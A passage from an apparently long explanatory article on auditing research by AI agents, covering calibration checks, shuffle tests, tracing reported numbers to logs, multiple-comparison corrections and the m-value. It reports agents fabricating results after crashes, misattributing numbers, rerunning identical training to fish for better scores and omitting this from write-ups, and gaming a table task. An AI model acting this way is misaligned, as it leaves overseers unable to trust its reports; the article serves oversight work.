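The method also misses some computing errors. A program that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would pass, because θ* comes from the prior too. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) stresses that the errors the method can detect depend on which quantity the analyst ranks. Ranking values of θ by how probable they make the data would expose this program, because θ* usually makes the data generated from it more probable than a random draw from the prior does. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which studies decisions by language models, reports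 evenly spread ranks from 999 simulations but warns that each parameter can pass separately even when the program gets the relationship between parameters wrong.

Vague priors cause a different problem: they can generate unrealistic data, on which a program may fail even if it works well on realistic data. Gelman and colleagues mention simulated air pollution that was denser than a black hole. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, instead test whether the computation works given the observed data, drawing the "true" values from the posterior for those data.

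Many analyses by agents, including the significance test in the sycophancy report, have no prior. *Statistical Workflow* suggests fixing a true value, simulating many datasets from it and counting how often the analysis gets the answer right. An overseer could simulate a training method that has no effect, with answers that cluster by template as strongly as the real ones. The agent's test should then report a significant effect 5% of the time. It will do so about 26% of the time if a template's counts before and after training are unrelated, and 11% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.8, the rate is 1%, which makes the test too cautious.

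### Testing the whole pipeline

Even if the statistical program is correct, an agent can choose the wrong analysis or misread its output. The overseer can test these steps too, by giving the agent data with a known answer and checking its conclusion.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) took 11 datasets, each with a yes/no question, and shuffled every column separately to destroy any relationship between columns. An agent running on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model since superseded, analysed each real and each shuffled dataset 100 times, answering on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The runs differed in details that should not change a competent analyst's answer, such as column names.

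An affirmative conclusion had to pass two checks. The average answer on the real data had to be convincingly above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to differ enough. The researchers measured the second with the overlap between the two distributions of answers:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

This is 0 if the distributions have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The researchers set the limit at 0.2.

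Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. On the remaining one, about schools, the agent leaned towards yes with an average of 55.8, but the overlap was 0.28. A mortgage dataset had a lower average, 53.5, but its yes was better supported because the overlap was only 0.10. A single run could give a yes on any of the 11 datasets. When the agent found strong effects in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

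For the sycophancy result, the overseer can randomly swap the "before" and "after" labels, one whole template at a time. Swapping the labels of single prompts would break up the clusters and bring back the independence assumption that has already failed. The test should also cover the agent's search through 20 methods. If all 20 were useless and their results were independent, about 30% of such searches would still find at least one drop of 10 points or more, even with the agent's own standard error. Shuffling only the winning method's results would not account for this. Shuffling also can't show whether the reported analysis was typical. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that an analysis can use standard methods and reproducible code and still be unusual among those the agent could have reported.

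**Inserting a known effect.** An agent that always answered "no effect" would pass every shuffle test, so the overseer also needs data that contain an effect. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) used a well-known experiment in which job training raised people's earnings by $1,794. They replaced the experiment's control group with people from general surveys. These people differed so much from the trainees that a simple comparison made it look as if training had lowered earnings, by $8,498 with one survey and $15,205 with the other.

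Because a language model might have memorized the published answer, Chou and colleagues renamed the columns, resampled the people, and raised or lowered the trainees' earnings by a known amount. The model's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of change and were almost never close to the published $1,794, so it was not repeating the answer from memory.

The estimates can still be inaccurate. The model in this test had the data in its prompt but no statistical tools. Even with the researchers' full system, the median error was 19% for one comparison group and 52% for the other, though the system's critic refused to certify the less accurate analysis in 19 of 20 runs. Testing on newly generated data avoids the memory problem. *CausalDS* (Leban, 2026) provides a generator that invents a causal structure, simulates data from it and writes a story to go with them, so an overseer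 can produce a new test at any time.

**The smallest detectable effect.** For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest effect that a design can detect is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The first number is the threshold for significance, and the second is the extra margin needed to pass it 80% of the time. With the agent's standard error of 4.7 percentage points, the smallest detectable drop in sycophancy is about 13 points. With the standard error of 8.2 points that allows for clustering, it is about 23. The reported drop of 10 points is smaller than both, so the experiment was too small to reliably detect a drop of that size.

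With a design this weak, significant results also tend to overstate the drop. By the agent's calculation, only drops of at least 9.3 points count as significant, so if the true drop were 5 points, any significant estimate would be at least 1.86 times the true value. Adding templates would help much more than adding prompts to the existing ones. Doubling the number of templates would raise the independent information from the equivalent of 67 unrelated prompts to 133, while doubling the prompts per template would raise it only to about 77.

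The calculation matters most when an agent reports finding nothing. The second of Fa and Culjak's vitamin D analyses found no effect, but it could reliably detect only a change of about 0.08 points or more per 10 nmol/L, nearly twice the effect in the first. When an agent reports "we found no sign of deception", an overseer should likewise ask how much deception the test would have missed.

### Revising until the checks pass

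These tests have the same weakness as predictive checks, because an agent can keep revising its analysis until it passes. Gelman and colleagues take this objection seriously. They note that the analyst would have been satisfied with the first model if the data had come out differently, and that the final model's probabilities don't take this into account. For example, their forecast for the 2020 American election at one point gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote. That seemed too high, so they looked for mistakes, found some real bugs and made other improvements, and the figure fell to 98%. They might not have looked for mistakes if the first figure had seemed more plausible.

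In their defence, they say they use each failure to understand the problem and justify each change, rather than searching for the model that fits best. They also argue that a model that has passed severe tests is often more trustworthy than one registered in advance and never tested. This defence is convincing for analysts who want to know what is wrong with their model, but much less so for an agent whose training may have rewarded it for passing tests.

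The best answer is for the overseer to have someone write 20 new templates after the agent has finished, and to run the original and the trained model on them. The agent should commit to a prediction, such as a drop of at least 5 points, before anyone sees the models' answers, so that it can't reinterpret the results afterward. A developer can similarly freeze the description of a method before its results are known.

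When new data are too expensive, a complete log lets the overseer test the whole process, including revisions, by running it on many shuffled datasets and counting how often it ends in a claim. This gives a false-alarm rate for the search, which no check on the final model can provide. The log has to come from software that the agent cannot edit. Fa and Culjak describe an automated system, POPPER, that makes a series of attempts to falsify a hypothesis while controlling the overall false-alarm rate. But POPPER works on existing databases, and they insist that reanalysis cannot replace an experiment designed to distinguish between rival explanations.

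### What the makers of agents release

Most of these tests require more than the finished report. Ding and colleagues based an eight-item checklist for reports on their survey of 24 research systems. They measured how many systems met the first five items but only proposed the other three.

| Item to disclose | Minimum evidence | Systems that disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Where humans intervened | A list of the points | 88% |
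| Code | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Number of attempts and how the authors chose among them | The number and the selection rule | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | Enough to rerun the work | 38% |
| How the authors checked novelty | The method and a sample of checks | 38% |
| Strength of the baselines | Their source and how much tuning they received | Not measured |
| Independence of the reviewer | An evaluator other than the system that produced the claim | Not measured |
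| Hypotheses registered in advance | A timestamped registration | Not measured |

A trace should include the seed, the prompts, the calls to other programs, the model used and the outputs, so that a reader can reconstruct the run. A screenshot or a selected transcript isn't enough. The 38% figure overstates how many systems meet this standard, because it counts systems that released either seeds or traces. Ding and colleagues' full listing shows seeds for only three of the 24 systems.

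One person coded all the systems from the full papers, and a second recoded ten of them. The two agreed 90% of the time on which artifacts the makers had released, but 60% on novelty checks and on disclosure of how results were selected, and 50% on how autonomous a system was. The second coder read only abstracts, which rarely mention seeds or prompts, so the comparison cannot confirm that the first coder read the papers correctly. Ding and colleagues treat the rates for novelty and selection as rough indications and put more trust in those for released artifacts. They did not test whether the released code runs, so the share of systems that an outsider could rerun may be well below 83%.

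## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

Numbers are the easiest claims to check, because the agent's files should show where each one came from. A number's provenance is the record of which run, setting and file produced it.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do research that no one had done before. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to fifteen of their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents running on frontier models attempted all fifteen follow-ups. For each one, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and submitted a new paper with the code and logs behind it.

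An AI judge then answered a list of yes/no questions about each of the 135 papers. The questions formed three gates.

| Gate | Typical question | Papers that passed, out of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Does each reported value trace to a recorded output? | 21 |
| Completeness | Did the agent hand in every required file, such as a plan written before the experiments? | 1 |
| Sufficiency | Does the work reach the targets the scientist set? | 0 |

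The agents knew these conditions in advance. A paper had to pass every question to pass a gate. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, graded each paper four times, and a question counted as passed if the paper passed it in at least three gradings. An agent running on the same model wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity gate. Requiring only 90% of the integrity questions would have raised the total from 21 to 31, so most of the papers that failed had missed more than one question.

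Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 described something other than what the code did, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the agent's records, and 68 claimed work that the agent never did. In one project, the agent planned to test four variants of a method at two sizes but left the smaller size out of the script that launched the runs. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished. Because that program took its list of experiments from the same script, it reported 41 out of 41 complete even though four planned runs were missing.

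### Misattributed and invented numbers

When a number contradicts the records, the agent may have invented it. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave ten machine-learning projects to Claude Code, a coding agent then running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AI judge with access to the code and logs found that the results of eight projects were based on synthetic or placeholder data. The logs showed that when an experiment crashed, the agent tended to generate plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate anything.

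In *Beyond fabrication*, Mosab Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined whether invented numbers also explained the failures in *Into the Unknown*. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings rather than results, 158 matched the right result in the agent's files, and 53 were unsupported. Among the unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed, meaning the value was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six had no source. Adjusted for how the sample was drawn, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

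One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the matching entry was the standard deviation of a different run. Another credited its method with a score of 0.9992 that the baseline had achieved. A third reported that its quantum circuits cost 1.57 times as much, but the matching entry was a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The six numbers with no matching entry weren't clearly fabricated. Some came from earlier literature, and others looked like calculations that the agent had done while writing and never saved.

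Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, found the same fault in an older research system, AI Scientist-v2. On one task, the system's chosen solution scored 22.79, but its paper reported 25.39, a score from an ablation run, which tests what happens when one component is removed. The model that wrote the paper was given summaries of every stage of the project and used a number from the wrong one. This kind of error was the cause in four of the seven papers whose scores Meng and colleagues could not confirm. It didn't always make the results look better, since one of the four papers reported a score 4.7% too low.

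A misattributed number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one. If the baseline's score appears under the new method's name, the paper's main comparison is worthless. Misattribution suggests poor record-keeping, though, whereas invention suggests that nothing else in the report can be trusted.

### Checks that need only the paper

Two tools from psychology check for errors without access to the underlying files. The first, statcheck, extracts a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that reflects the sample size) and the p-value from an article's text. It recalculates the p-value from the other two numbers and checks whether the result matches the reported one, allowing for rounding. For example, a t statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.055, but 2.0 could have been rounded from 2.05, which gives p = 0.0498, so statcheck accepts "p < .05".

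In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on about 258,000 results from 16,695 articles. Half the articles contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an error that may have changed whether a result counted as significant. Statcheck detected only about two-thirds of the results that a manual search found, mostly because it skips tables and results in non-standard formats.

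The second tool, GRIM, tests whether a reported mean is possible. The review *Tools of the data detective* gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. Their ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 174 gives a mean of 6.96 and a total of 175 gives 7.00, so 6.98 is impossible.

The sycophancy report passes both tests. Its p-value of 0.035 follows from its z of 2.1, and 30% of 200 answers is a whole number, 60. A figure of 30.3% would have failed the second test. But if the agent had copied 30% from the results of one of the other 19 methods, tested on the same 200 prompts, the report would still have passed both.

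### Searching the files for the number

An overseer who has the files can search them for each reported number. This catches a number that appears nowhere, but not a misattributed one, which is in the files by definition. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, a simple search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

The files also contain so many values that chance matches are common. When the researchers altered the reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% still matched a value in them. In the sycophancy project, a search for 0.3 would find a match even if the overall rate were wrong, because one of the 20 templates produced three sycophantic answers out of ten.

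### A checker that looks for the right source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that checks whether the matching entry describes the same quantity as the paper. It uses no AI model, so it gives the same result every time.

1. **Collect the claims.** The checker takes numbers with at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It stores the words around each one, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
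2. **Collect the evidence.** It lists every number in the result files, along with the words that label it, including the file's name. It leaves out the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number written there is no evidence that an experiment produced it. It also sets aside entries from bulk data.
3. **Match the value.** An entry u matches a reported number v with d decimal places if |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. For percentages, the checker also tries 100 × u.
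4. **Score the context.** If C is the set of words around the claim and E the set of words labelling the entry, the score is

   s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

   With eight words around the claim, four on the entry and three in common, s = 3 / (√9 × √8) ≈ 0.35. The checker keeps the best-scoring match.
5. **Try nearby false values.** It changes the last digit of the claim by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in each direction and repeats steps 3 and 4 for each of these decoys. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. Then

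   p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys)

6. **Decide.** The checker certifies the number if s is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the reported value has to outscore all of them.

Step 5 follows the same logic as a predictive check. The decoys' scores form a reference distribution that shows how well a false value would score in these files by coincidence.

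In one paper, the agent reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The better of two matching entries was 0.87487, with the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the number. In another paper, the agent reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. It matched 24 entries, but the best was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. A score of 0.12 would have cleared the threshold for context. People who labelled the two numbers without seeing the verdicts agreed with both.

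The decoys can also keep the checker from certifying a correct number. In the sycophancy report, one decoy for the 30% figure is 40%, which happens to be the real rate before training. If both result files label their figure only "sycophancy_rate", the decoy may score as high as the claim. Then p is at least 2/11, or about 0.18, which is too high for the checker to certify the claim. File names containing "before" and "after" could prevent this if the report uses the same words.

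### What a verdict is worth

The researchers fixed the thresholds before labelling any numbers. Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable, meaning the labellers found the right source for them. The 95% interval for this precision is 84% to 97%. In papers the researchers had set aside until the end, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The checker certifies only about a quarter of reported results. Among those it did not certify, 57% were traceable in one sample and 72% in the other, so an overseer who treated every uncertified number as false would usually be wrong. The checker missed some traceable results because their sentences contained several numbers, which weakened the word match, and others because a vaguely labelled entry scored higher than the correct one.

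The test's two parts, the context score and the decoys, catch different faults. Against the human labels, the context score alone reached a precision of 92%, and adding the decoys only made the checker miss more traceable numbers. But on values constructed to be wrong, the decoys cut false certifications from 18.9% to 1.3%. An overseer should keep the decoys if they suspect invented numbers, but could drop them if they worry mainly about sloppy attribution.

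Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave an AI verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, the same labelling guide, passages and three best-matching entries that the human labellers saw. It recognised nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. The published totals for 129 of the numbers imply the following breakdown.

| Checker | AI verifier | Numbers | Traceable |
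|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies | Accepts | 52 | 51 |
| Certifies | Rejects | 5 | 0 |
| Does not certify | Accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Does not certify | Rejects | 22 | 3 |

When the checker and the AI verifier both accept a number, the overseer can usually move on. Any number the AI verifier rejects deserves attention, even if the checker certified it, because only three of the 27 numbers the verifier rejected were traceable. A person needs to check the 50 numbers in the third row, starting with those that matter most to the decision.

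These counts are small, and the human labels are not perfect. The first labeller relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels and gave 15 the same label. The other five all changed towards "wrong source", so the true precision may be a little lower than 92%.

### How much depends on the judge

*Into the Unknown* gives a verdict on each paper as a whole, which is more fragile than a verdict on a single number. The integrity gate had about 18 questions per paper, and a paper that failed any one of them failed the gate. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of questions at random, a faultless paper would still fail the gate about 30% of the time. Taking the majority of four gradings reduces random errors but doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

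Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same questions and instructions. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6-Astra, had passed six. Claude passed seven that GPT-6-Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6-Astra had passed. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and those running on open-weight models last. Claude was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, which makes it, but with 30 papers this could be chance. The two judges also ran in different software, which may explain some of the disagreement.

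Nobody has established which judge was right where they disagreed. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-6-Astra's verdicts with the opinions of the original scientists, and it agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had met its goal. But the scientists judged the papers by reading them and were not asked whether the numbers matched the logs. The ranking of the agents therefore seems more reliable than the figure of 21 passes out of 135.

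A judge can also miss problems because it checks too few numbers. The official judge asked only two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers, so it covered mainly headline results. It rated the agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly on integrity as the one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Yet the checker, which examines every number it can, certified 14% of the Claude agent's numbers and 63% of the GPT agent's.

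Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute such gaps to how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled samples the checker certified about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6-Sol and for the other agents. This argument is weak because they chose the samples so that about 40% of the numbers were certified, which makes the agents look more alike than they are. Also, if the checker had found only half of GPT-5.6-Sol's traceable numbers, it could hardly have certified 63% of all the agent's numbers. Some agents probably label their results more clearly, so an overseer shouldn't use the certified share to rank agents by honesty.

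### Recording the source while writing

With better records, no one would have to work out afterwards which run produced a number. Many projects already use experiment trackers, which log the settings and results of each run. But as Ding and colleagues point out, using a tracker does not require anyone to compare its log with what the agent wrote.

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes a system that lets a reader trace a number in the text to a table, then to the output file, and finally to the lines of code that produced it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a log that software can add to but never rewrite, so any revision an agent makes to a claim stays visible.

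Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, a research system that tags each sentence containing a number with a reference to a line in the experiment log. A program then compares the number in the sentence with the one on that line. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched. Most of the 12 mismatches were false alarms, in which the program flagged numbers such as the memory size of a graphics card.

That is far more than the quarter or so of results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker certifies, but this check is less demanding. The program accepts differences of up to 5% and doesn't test whether the log line describes the right quantity. If the agent reported the baseline's score as its own and tagged the baseline's line, the number would pass. The system also strips the tags from the finished paper, so an overseer would have to ask for the tagged draft and run a context check on it.

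Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers into the report directly from result files with descriptive labels. This prevents copying errors and makes each number's source easy to find, although an agent can still insert a number from the wrong file.

### What a traced number leaves open

A number can be traced correctly to its run even when the experiment is worthless. The invented results in *MLR-Bench* are the clearest example. When an agent's experiment crashes and the agent writes a script to simulate the results, running that script still produces a real output file. The checker could certify a number copied correctly from that file as traceable. The finding that most unsupported numbers are misattributed therefore doesn't show that agents have stopped making up data. To rule out made-up data, someone has to read the code and find out where the data came from.

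The experiment may also measure the wrong thing. One task in Meng and colleagues' audit was to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster. One agent's program moved values between columns within each row, which raised the score but scrambled the table. Another agent's program did the same, but only two of five AI judges flagged it, so the audit recorded no violation.

The text around a correct number can still be wrong. Meng and colleagues reran ScientistOne's programs and confirmed its scores on every task where they could compare them. But one of its papers described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, when the program was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

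Even if the 30% in the sycophancy report comes from the correct file, it is still the result of one training run, measured on clustered prompts, for the best of 20 methods.

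## Asking how many other analyses could have been reported

The agent's log lists 20 methods, but its report describes only one. To judge the reported drop in sycophancy, an overseer needs to know what else the agent could have reported, including the other 19 methods and other ways of analysing the method it chose to report.

An analysis path is one complete set of choices that leads from the raw data to a reported result. Suppose the trained model refused to answer some of the 200 prompts. The agent could leave those prompts out or count each refusal as an honest answer, and a competent analyst could defend either choice. Five choices with three options each would give 243 paths.

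P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant or welcome result, then reporting only that one. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in 2013 that the same problem can arise when the analyst runs only one analysis, and they called this the garden of forking paths. For example, if the agent looks at the answers before deciding what to do about refusals, different answers might have led to a different decision, and the p-value doesn't account for that. A multiverse analysis deals with the problem by running all the defensible analyses and showing the full spread of results.

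Even experts can get widely different results from the same data. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, attribute such disagreements to many reasonable decisions adding up, not to mistakes.

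### The best of twenty useless methods

If a training method has no effect, its measured drop in sycophancy will still differ from zero by chance. By the agent's own calculation, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so the best of 20 useless methods would appear to reduce sycophancy by

1.87 × 4.7 ≈ 8.8 percentage points

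The agent's 10-point drop is barely larger than that. A single useless method has a 1.75% chance of showing a drop of 10 points or more. (This is half the agent's p-value, which also counts increases.) The chance that at least one of 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0175)²⁰ ≈ 0.30

This calculation treats the 20 comparisons as independent, which they are not if the agent tested the original model only once. If that model's score before the training was high by chance, all 20 methods would look good. If the shared score accounts for half the variance of each difference, the 20 results have a correlation of 0.5, and the search has fewer independent chances to produce a good result by luck. Clustering by template has the opposite effect, because it raises the standard error to about 8.2 points.

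| Standard error | Are the 20 comparisons independent? | Average drop for the best useless method | Chance of a drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 points | Yes | 9 points | 30% |
| 4.7 points | No, correlation 0.5 | 6 points | 16% |
| 8.2 points | Yes | 15 points | 91% |
| 8.2 points | No, correlation 0.5 | 11 points | 55% |

Even the most favourable row gives a false-alarm rate more than three times the usual 5%. The problem also grows with the number of candidates tried. One automated study of alignment methods tried roughly 150 to get its best result. Under the assumptions in the top row, the best of 150 useless candidates would show an average drop of more than 12 points.

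### Counting every attempt

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 methods, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the agent would need a drop of about 14 points to reach it, even with the smaller standard error. Equivalently, the overseer can multiply the p-value by 20, which turns 0.035 into 0.70. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, no matter how the tests are correlated, but it can miss real effects.

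Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This doesn't help the agent here, because its winner still has to pass the 0.0025 threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is designed instead to limit the share of false findings among everything reported. It suits an agent that submits a list of promising methods for further testing, where a few mistakes would do little harm.

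Each of these corrections requires knowing the number of tests, which an agent's report may understate. Suppose the log shows that, while debugging, the agent scored every method with three versions of the grading instructions, for a total of 60 attempts. If the attempts were independent, useless methods would produce at least one 10-point drop 65% of the time, and the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0008.

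A run counts if its score could have influenced what the agent did next, even if the agent later found a real bug in it. A run that crashed before producing a score doesn't count. An agent that looks for bugs only after disappointing results will fix some that lowered its scores but miss any that may have raised them.

Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *OmniScientist*, describe a research system that leaves less of this to the agent. Its program checks for multiple comparisons and for hypotheses written after the results were known. The researchers warn that a wider search leaves more room for repeated testing. When an experiment finds nothing, the system goes back to looking for ideas, so a correction that counted only the tests in the final experiment would leave out the earlier experiments that failed.

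**Repeating the same method.** An agent can also run this kind of search by repeating a single method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. They gave two agents, one running on Anthropic's Fable 5 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. They compared the agents' results with the improvement from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

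Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Sol's produced 35% of the human researchers' gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after Owen and Bye excluded the out-of-scope part and adjusted for slower training. Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised the effect of doing this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, while Sol left them out of its own entirely.

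Owen and Bye don't know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the effect on the score is the same. The best of five identical runs scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the method's true mean, and the best of ten scores 1.54 above it. An overseer should therefore count runs as well as methods, and check whether the baseline had as many runs.

### Agents with opposite beliefs

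Search can also bias the analysis of data that nobody can collect again. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou tested whether an agent's stated beliefs would influence its results on four disputed questions: how immigration affects public support for welfare, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria influences body weight.

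For each question they wrote two personas, each a short paragraph telling the agent what it believed. One persona considered immigration broadly beneficial, for example, and the other wanted much tougher immigration laws. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and those working on the same question had the same data. They were told to analyse the data rigorously and were never asked for a particular answer. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, saw the results of earlier rounds before planning the next, and then chose one of the 100 to report. With 20 agents per persona, this produced 160 reports.

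On all four questions, the agents' results leaned towards the views in their personas. Agents with pro-immigration personas tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, and those with anti-immigration personas tended to report that it reduces it. For each percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.0 points on average. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 2.8 points.

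The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.8 points, so two-fifths of the original gap could arise with no relationship in the data.

An AI reviewer running on a different company's model looked for errors serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy, and it passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). The researchers also had three people with PhD-level training in statistics review each report in a sample of 40, and 31 of those reports (78%) passed with a majority of their reviewers.

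These figures do not show that the analyses were equally good. Before the review, another AI agent had repaired faulty significance tests, which probably raised the pass rate. The human reviewers often disagreed, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on 28 of the 40 reports, fewer than the 31 that a reviewer who passed everything would have matched.

The figures do show that reading a report is a poor way to detect a selective search. The reviewers received a summary of the chosen analysis that was about as detailed as a published paper and included nothing about the other 99.

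Reviewers who can see the log do somewhat better. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets and gave an AI auditor the full log of each. The auditor rejected 23% of the analyses run with neutral instructions and 57% of those run with instructions that openly encouraged p-hacking. But the instructions still influenced the conclusions of the analyses that passed. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the persona encouraged to p-hack than with the most sceptical one.

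In that experiment, describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect compared with telling the agent to look for support. Miao and colleagues got a large effect from beliefs alone, but their personas held strong views and their agents had 100 attempts each. So it is hard to say how much a milder hint, such as a developer's remark that a new training method looks promising, would sway a research agent.

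### Exploring and choosing

Because the agents logged every analysis, Miao and colleagues could see where the bias entered. In the first round, agents with opposite personas got nearly identical results on average. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds as the agents decided what to try next. Choosing which analysis to report widened the gap further, since the result an agent reported was closer to its persona's belief than its average result in the tenth round.

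The agents' notes show how exploring can go wrong without obvious misconduct. Two agents with opposite personas fitted nearly the same simple model and got the same slightly negative estimate. The one opposed to immigration recorded it as a consistent finding. The one in favour suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate and planned further adjustments. Either response could appear in a good paper, but each agent was more critical of the result it didn't expect.

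The personas also led the agents to different measures. Analyses that used the flow of new immigrants usually gave positive estimates, while those that used the total number of foreign-born residents usually gave negative ones. The agents that favoured immigration had about twice the odds of using the flow.

An overseer can remove the bias that comes from choosing a result by fixing in advance which one the agent will report, or by averaging all 100. Neither step removes the bias that comes from exploring, because the log contains only what the agent decided to try. To address that bias, the overseer needs analyses from agents with other expectations, or a list of options that someone drew up before seeing any results.

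### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. They define it as

m(t₀) = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

Here D is the fixed dataset, A is an analysis path drawn at random from the acceptable ones, T(D, A) is the result of applying that path to the data, and t₀ is the reported result. The formula doubles the smaller of two shares, the share of paths with results at least as low as t₀ and the share with results at least as high.

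Suppose an overseer collects 200 acceptable analyses of the sycophancy data, and six of them show a drop of 10 points or more. The m-value is 2 × 6/200 = 0.06. Its standard error would be about 0.02 if the 200 analyses were independent.

An m-value is like a p-value, except that it compares the reported result with results from other analyses of the same data, rather than from the same analysis of other data. An overseer can use the two together. If the p-value is small and the m-value is large, the result is significant and typical of what other analysts would have found. If both are small, the significance may depend on an unusual choice of analysis. A program estimates the m-value by counting, as in a posterior predictive check, but agents have to supply the distribution.

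For the immigration question, a language model wrote three personas, one in favor of immigration, one against it and one neutral. Twenty agents with each persona ran about 100 analyses apiece. A review removed analyses with serious errors, leaving 4,392 of roughly 6,000. Each agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so the whole set cost about $100, and it can be used to check any number of reports on the same question.

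In the middle 95% of these analyses, z ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could yield a strongly significant fall in support for welfare or a significant rise. The corresponding range of effect sizes was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% confidence interval, which therefore showed only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If people chose their analyses the same way the agents did, 5% of the m-values would fall below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses.

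### How far to trust an m-value

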